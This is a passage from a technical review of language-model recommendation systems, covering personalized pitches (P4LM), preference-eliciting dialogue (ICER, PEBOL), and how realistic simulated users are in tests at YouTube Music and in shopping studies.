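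This argument depends on the recommender being right about what is good for the user, and its evidence is a predicted rating. That rating estimates how many stars the user would give a film, not whether they would be glad to have spent this evening on it. The rewards also don't make P4LM more cautious when the predicted rating is low. The personalization reward model is trained on comparisons between two pitches for the same user and film, so it learns which pitch is more personal, not whether the film suits the user. In the earlier toy example, P4LM could get as high a reward for an enthusiastic pitch for film B, which had a predicted rating of 0.2, as for one for film A, which had 0.8. The team considered training a reward model to predict the rating from the text, but thought it was too strong an assumption that the text alone would reveal it.

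A pitch can also mislead when everything it says about the film is true. Annelien Smets of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel separates factual errors in recommendation explanations from unfaithful accounts of how the system works. "If you like dark films, you'll love this" sounds like the reason for the recommendation, but the system chose the film because of a high dot product, which may reflect something else. None of P4LM's rewards measures whether the stated reason matches the actual one.

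### Publication and later work

P4LM had a lukewarm reception at first. Four reviewers for ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, gave it 3, 5, 6 and 5, according to Tencent Cloud's *ICLR2024推荐系统投稿论文一览* (2023), a list of submissions on recommender systems. The lowest score that favors acceptance is 6. The ELM paper got 5, 8, 6 and 8.

A revised version, *Factual and Tailored Recommendation Endorsements using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2024 at the first Conference on Language Modeling. According to its abstract, reproduced in Hugging Face's *COLM2024 papers*, this version keeps the rewards for precision and appeal but replaces the other two, which had the weakest support in the 2023 experiments, with preference coverage and prioritization of preferences. It also adds Amazon product reviews and reports that P4LM's texts are more appealing and better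 tailored according to both automatic scores and human raters, though the abstract doesn't claim that they are more accurate.

Another Google team has since built a public dataset for this kind of work, *REGEN* (Sayana and Pham, 2025). The team used Gemini 1.5 Flash to add two kinds of text to Amazon reviews: critiques, such as "I'd prefer a black one" about a red pen, and narratives, such as reasons to buy a product or summaries of a user's tastes. Unlike P4LM, which never had to choose the item, a model given this task must predict the next purchase and write about it, based on a purchase history and sometimes a critique.

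With critiques, the right office product was among the top ten predictions in 14.0% of cases, up from 12.4% without them. In clothing, with more than 370,000 items, the share rose from 12.6% to 13.6%. Some gain is unsurprising, because Gemini wrote each critique to point from one purchase toward the next, which is the item the model has to predict. Sayana and Pham compared two designs. In one, a conventional recommender chooses the item and a small language model writes about it. In the other, a single language model does both. The single model was slightly worse at choosing items, and a wrong choice could spoil the whole narrative.

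REGEN scores its narratives by how closely their wording and meaning match the reference texts. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* shows how little such scores can reveal about accuracy. The study used language models to break Amazon reviews into individual statements, then checked whether these supported the statements in generated explanations. The explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 for semantic similarity, yet only 4% to 33% of their statements were supported. Some unsupported statements may be true but missing from the review, so these figures probably overstate the errors. Even so, checking each statement is a better basis for a precision reward than P4LM's single score, because a false claim would be counted even when the text around it was copied from the plot.

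*Shielded RecRL* (2026) addresses a different risk, that training a system to explain its recommendations will change what it recommends. It trains the language model with reinforcement learning and blocks those updates from reaching the recommender. P4LM's training also leaves the recommender's embeddings unchanged. Neither method prevents pitches from indirectly influencing later recommenders after release. If a persuasive pitch leads someone to watch a film they would otherwise have skipped, that choice can enter the next recommender's training data and may then be treated as a sign of the person's taste.

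## Asking about preferences and testing on simulated users

P4LM and EAGLE both depend on a user's past ratings, which a new user doesn't have. A system can ask new users about their preferences, but people have little patience for questions, so it has to choose them well.

### What a question is worth

A good question is one whose answer could change the recommendation. Take film A at (1, 0) and film B at (0, 1) again, and suppose the system thinks a new user is equally likely to be at (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8). Either film has an expected score of 0.5. If the system asks which film sounds better and gets an honest answer, it can recommend the one that scores 0.8, so asking raises the expected score by 0.3.

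Now suppose the two possibilities are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). Film A is the better choice in both cases, with an expected score of 0.75. A question that tells the two cases apart would reveal something about the user, but it is worth nothing, because the user gets film A either way. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of information:

EVOI(question) = expected score of the best recommendation after the answer − expected score of the best recommendation now

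Ryu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, describe a film recommender that chooses its questions this way. It keeps a probability distribution over the user's embedding and updates it after every answer. It can show a few films and ask for a favorite, or name one film and ask whether the user wants something more or less romantic. A concept activation vector represents "romantic". When no question would be useful enough to ask, the system recommends some films. The user can accept one, or reject them all and say what should be different.

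### Conversations generated from embeddings

The purpose of ICER is to produce training data, because few public conversations between people and recommenders exist. A language model told to play a film fan can write such conversations, but its stated tastes may not fit together as any real person's would. ICER avoids this by separating what the user decides from how the user says it:

1. The system picks the embedding of a real MovieLens user and hides it from the recommender.
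2. Formulas generate each decision from the embedding, with some randomness. A film with a higher dot product is more likely to be the user's choice, for example.
3. Templates turn the decisions of both sides into stock sentences.
4. Gemini Ultra rewrites the sentences one turn at a time. It sees only the conversation so far, because a model that could see later turns sometimes had users respond to things nobody had mentioned yet.

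In one sample, the user turns down a more romantic film, and Gemini Ultra adds that the user is "not in the mood for love stories". The embedding determined the decision, but the language model invented the reason because its instructions ask for a brief rationale. Later the user asks for something less serious and picks a comedy, yet the next two suggestions include *The Revenant*. The rewritten text calls it "a gripping survival drama", but rewording can't correct a poor choice made in an earlier step.

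Ryu and colleagues produced 100,000 dialogues of up to seven exchanges and had raters check 600 of them. Between 94.6% and 99.4% of the ratings were positive on each of eight criteria, including consistency, accuracy and naturalness. In a side-by-side comparison, raters preferred the rewritten version to the template version 84% of the time. They also found the user's preferences more consistent in the rewritten version 68% of the time, although both versions contain the same decisions. As with P4LM, fluent writing may have raised the scores for other qualities.

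A second test measured whether the dialogues help a language model recommend films. Gemini Pro had to pick which of two films a user would prefer, one from the top quarter of that user's predicted scores and one from the bottom quarter. With only a short profile of the user, it was right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding seven exchanges of ICER dialogue raised this to 61.3%. Dialogues between two language models that used the same kinds of question reached 59.7%, a difference within the margin of error, and unrestricted chats between them reached 56.6%.

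ICER should have had a clear advantage in this comparison because its simulated users answer from the full embedding, while the language models playing users had only the short profile. The small gain suggests that much of the embedding's information does not reach Gemini Pro in a usable form.

### Teaching a language model to ask

ICER's recommender can ask only two kinds of question, whereas a language model can ask any kind. But nobody has a large collection of ideal questions to train a language model on. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz, Boutilier and Meshi (2025) create such a collection by taking user profiles apart.

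The method is adapted from image generators, which learn to create pictures by removing noise added to existing ones. Here the "noise" is missing information. Gemini 2.0 sorts a written profile into fields such as genre, humor and directors, ranks them from general to specific, and writes questions that would reveal their contents. The system then deletes the answers one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. Each deletion produces a training example in which the model is given the incomplete profile and must produce the question that would restore the missing answer. Running the sequence in reverse gives a conversation that starts with genres and ends with details.

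The team trained Gemma, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to ask the questions and trained another copy to answer them from the full profile. After at most ten questions, they compared the reconstructed profile with the original using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Training the questioner raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68. As intended, the trained model tended to ask about genre and era early, directors and visual style later, and special effects and humor last.

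These results show that the model learned to fill in fields describing a user's tastes, but not that its questions are useful, because Montazeralghaem and colleagues never measured whether the answers improve a recommendation. Under EVOI, a question about directors has no value if every possible answer leads to the same film, but here it gets credit for every name it recovers. The simulated users also make the task easier because their tastes are described in the same fields the questions ask about, whereas a real person who has never thought about visual style may have no answer.

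### Keeping track of what is still uncertain

Another group, Austin, Korikov and colleagues, had already proposed using explicit probabilities to decide what to ask and a language model only to word the questions. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) presents their method, PEBOL. They argue that a language model on its own tends either to keep asking about a taste it has already found or to waste questions on unpromising items.

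PEBOL gives every item two numbers, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1. The item's estimated appeal is a / (a + b), or 0.5 at the start. Suppose the user says yes to a children's film. A small language model estimates the probability *p* that each item's description implies "children's film", perhaps 0.9 for *The Lion King* and 0.1 for *Titanic*. PEBOL adds *p* to *a* and 1 − *p* to *b*. The estimated appeal of *The Lion King* rises to 1.9 / (1.9 + 1.1), or 0.63, and that of *Titanic* falls to 1.1 / (1.1 + 1.9), or 0.37.

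The two numbers define a probability distribution that narrows as evidence accumulates. To choose its next question, one version of PEBOL draws a random value from each item's distribution, takes the item with the highest value, and has GPT-3.5 ask a yes-or-no question about one of its features. That item is usually one with a high estimate, but sometimes it is an uncertain one, so the system keeps exploring.

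Austin and colleagues tested this on simulated users who each liked one item out of 100. The score was 1 if that item was recommended first, 0.5 if it was second, and so on down to 0 outside the top ten. After ten questions on Yelp restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, while Gemini Pro, working from all 100 descriptions, averaged 0.17. The gap was smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and almost disappeared for recipes (0.17 against 0.16). When the team removed the list of features PEBOL had already asked about, its restaurant score fell to 0.16, so the probabilities alone are not enough. The language models in these tests date from 2023, so the results don't show whether current ones still need this kind of help.

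A system can also ask about preferences by showing pictures. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) describes PASTA, an agent that learns a person's taste in images over five turns. At each turn it shows four groups of pictures made from different expansions of the person's request, and the person picks the best group. When raters compared the final images, PASTA showed an 85% relative improvement over Gemini 1.5 Flash without this training, but a relative figure doesn't show how often they preferred each.

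The group also compared versions of PASTA trained on different data by having raters judge whether the images improved from turn to turn. Training on real people's choices helped, and adding simulated choices helped further, but training on simulated choices alone made the agent slightly worse than the untrained model.

### Forecasting a launch at YouTube Music

The best evidence that simulated users can predict real behavior comes from YouTube Music, where new users scroll through a list of artists and select the ones they like. The list adapts as they go. Testing a new way of choosing which artists to show is awkward, because each person goes through this step only once and a bad version can put them off the service.

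Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, simulated these newcomers with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, not with language models. One network generates a user's musical tastes, and another predicts whether that user selects or skips each artist and when the user stops. The team inferred the tastes of the real users in the training data from what they played in the weeks after signing up. The simulated users then went through YouTube Music's production software on test accounts, so the results included the effects of all its other components.

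The first new policy they tried favored artists that the user was likely to select. The table shows the change relative to the old policy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Source | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
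| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the eventual result than the live experiment did. But its narrower intervals are partly misleading because they reflect only chance differences among simulated users. As Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, adding more simulated users would narrow the intervals further without making the simulator more like real people.

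The team then used the simulator to choose among three improved versions of the policy. The chosen version raised the selection rate by 2.06% in a live experiment (0.20 to 3.92), and YouTube launched it. In another, less convincing test, the simulation ranked three settings of a different policy by number of artists selected. Its order matched that of a large live experiment, while only one of three smaller live samples got that order right. But the top two settings differed by just 0.04 percentage points in the large experiment, far less than the margin of error. The simulation and all three small samples got the order wrong for the number of artists shown.

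More selections don't necessarily mean better recommendations. An artist whom almost everyone selects reveals little about a particular listener, so a policy can collect many selections and get less information from each. The later policy partly addresses this by also giving credit to artists who cover more of the musical range.

Hsu and colleagues expect the method to work when a new policy is not radically different from the ones that produced the training data. Conversational assistants are a harder case, because a new one may behave unlike anything in that data and a simulated user has to write whole sentences in reply.

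### How realistic simulated shoppers are

To test how simulated users cope with such a change, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. About a fifth of the shopping tasks used a deliberately bad assistant, which was told to be unhelpful and confusing, for instance by subtly misreading keywords, and which searched for products using incomplete information. Participants then reviewed each turn and rated how they had felt. Average frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one.

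The team built three simulators from Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, such as to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at every turn. The team fine-tuned the third on the human conversations.

None of the simulators passed for human, and a classifier trained on real and simulated conversations told the two apart with 99% accuracy. Even a simple program using only single words and pairs of words reached 92%, so much of the difference lies in vocabulary. The fine-tuned simulator was less obviously artificial than the prompted one. A classifier whose simulated training examples all came from the prompted simulator mistook about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations for human ones.

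Meshi and colleagues gave the two data-driven simulators only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had done. They matched the human changes more closely than the simulator with only written instructions. For testing a new assistant, reacting as people would matters more than fooling a classifier. The YouTube Music simulator, for example, produced a good forecast without writing any text.

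The test covers only one kind of bad assistant, and a language model scored the frustration in the simulated conversations. Its scores for real conversations correlated only weakly with the participants' own reports (about 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People who only read the same conversations did no better, at 0.12. It is apparently hard to tell from a written conversation how annoyed someone is. Meshi and colleagues also leave open whether a recommender trained on a more realistic simulator serves real people better.

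### When the label gives away the ending

Developers often want to test an assistant on a particular kind of user, such as an impatient one. A common way to build a simulator of such users is to have a language model read complete old conversations and label each one, for example "the user ended up frustrated". The simulator then learns to reproduce the user's side of a conversation given its label. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove that this method gives wrong answers even if the simulator learns its training data perfectly.

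In their example, an assistant recommends one of two items. Users buy the first item 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. A new assistant always recommends the first item, so its true purchase rate is 80%. But the simulator starts each conversation with a label, "purchase" in half of the cases, and plays a user who fits that label whatever the assistant recommends. The simulated purchase rate therefore stays at 50% and doesn't show the improvement.

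Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias. The label comes from how a conversation ended, which depended partly on the old assistant and not only on the user. ICER avoids the problem because a user's embedding is fixed before the dialogue starts. The YouTube Music simulator may have a mild form of it, since the old sign-up process could have influenced what people listened to afterward. Hsu and colleagues expect that influence to fade over longer listening periods.

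The error also compounds over a conversation. Correcting for the change of assistant would mean multiplying together one correction factor per turn. If each factor has a variance of at least η, the variance of the product after T turns is at least

(1 + η)^T − 1

With η at 0.125, this lower bound is 0.27 after two turns and 1.03 after six.

The paper proposes three remedies. Developers can limit the labels to ones that describe the user before the conversation, such as a goal or a level of technical skill. They can have the simulator predict the user's current mood and intention from the conversation so far before it writes each reply. Or they can give the simulator the new assistant's instructions, so it can account for the assistant's behavior.

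In an experiment, the team trained simulators on shopping conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four unfamiliar ones. They measured how much the total number of words written by simulated users varied between conversations, and divided this variance by that of real users, so a value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation (standard practice) | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
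| The same, plus the assistant's instructions | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| State predicted at each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| State predicted at each turn, plus the assistant's instructions | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

Predicting the user's state at each turn accounts for most of the improvement. This helps outsiders, who often can't see a commercial assistant's instructions, although Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that a summary of the assistant's observed behavior could replace them. The simulated replies also became closer to people's in average length. With a very terse assistant, people wrote 11.7 words per turn, compared with 25.4 for the standard simulator and 11.8 for the best one.

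The turn-by-turn simulator matched the length of human conversations better than it matched how people behave in them. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its conversations averaged 4.78 turns, compared with 4.31 for people and 7.37 for standard practice. But its simulated users refined their requests step by step in only 30.2% of conversations, compared with 48.4% for people and 28.7% for standard practice. They also wrote highly detailed requests almost twice as often as people did. Tennenholtz and colleagues write that the turn-by-turn method "resolves these distortions", but their figures support this only for conversation length.

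The method also gives up control over outcomes, because the simulator's reactions depend on the assistant and so can't be guaranteed to end in frustration. To regain some control, the team set a starting mood and a level of patience in advance and let frustration develop from there. Simulated users with low patience became frustrated in 38.6% of conversations with a dry, long-winded assistant but in only 9.8% with a sympathetic one. A simulator given the label "ends frustrated" produced frustration in 75% to 78% of conversations with every assistant, so it can't be used to compare them. The human data cover shoppers in general, so nobody has yet checked the 38.6% figure against impatient people.
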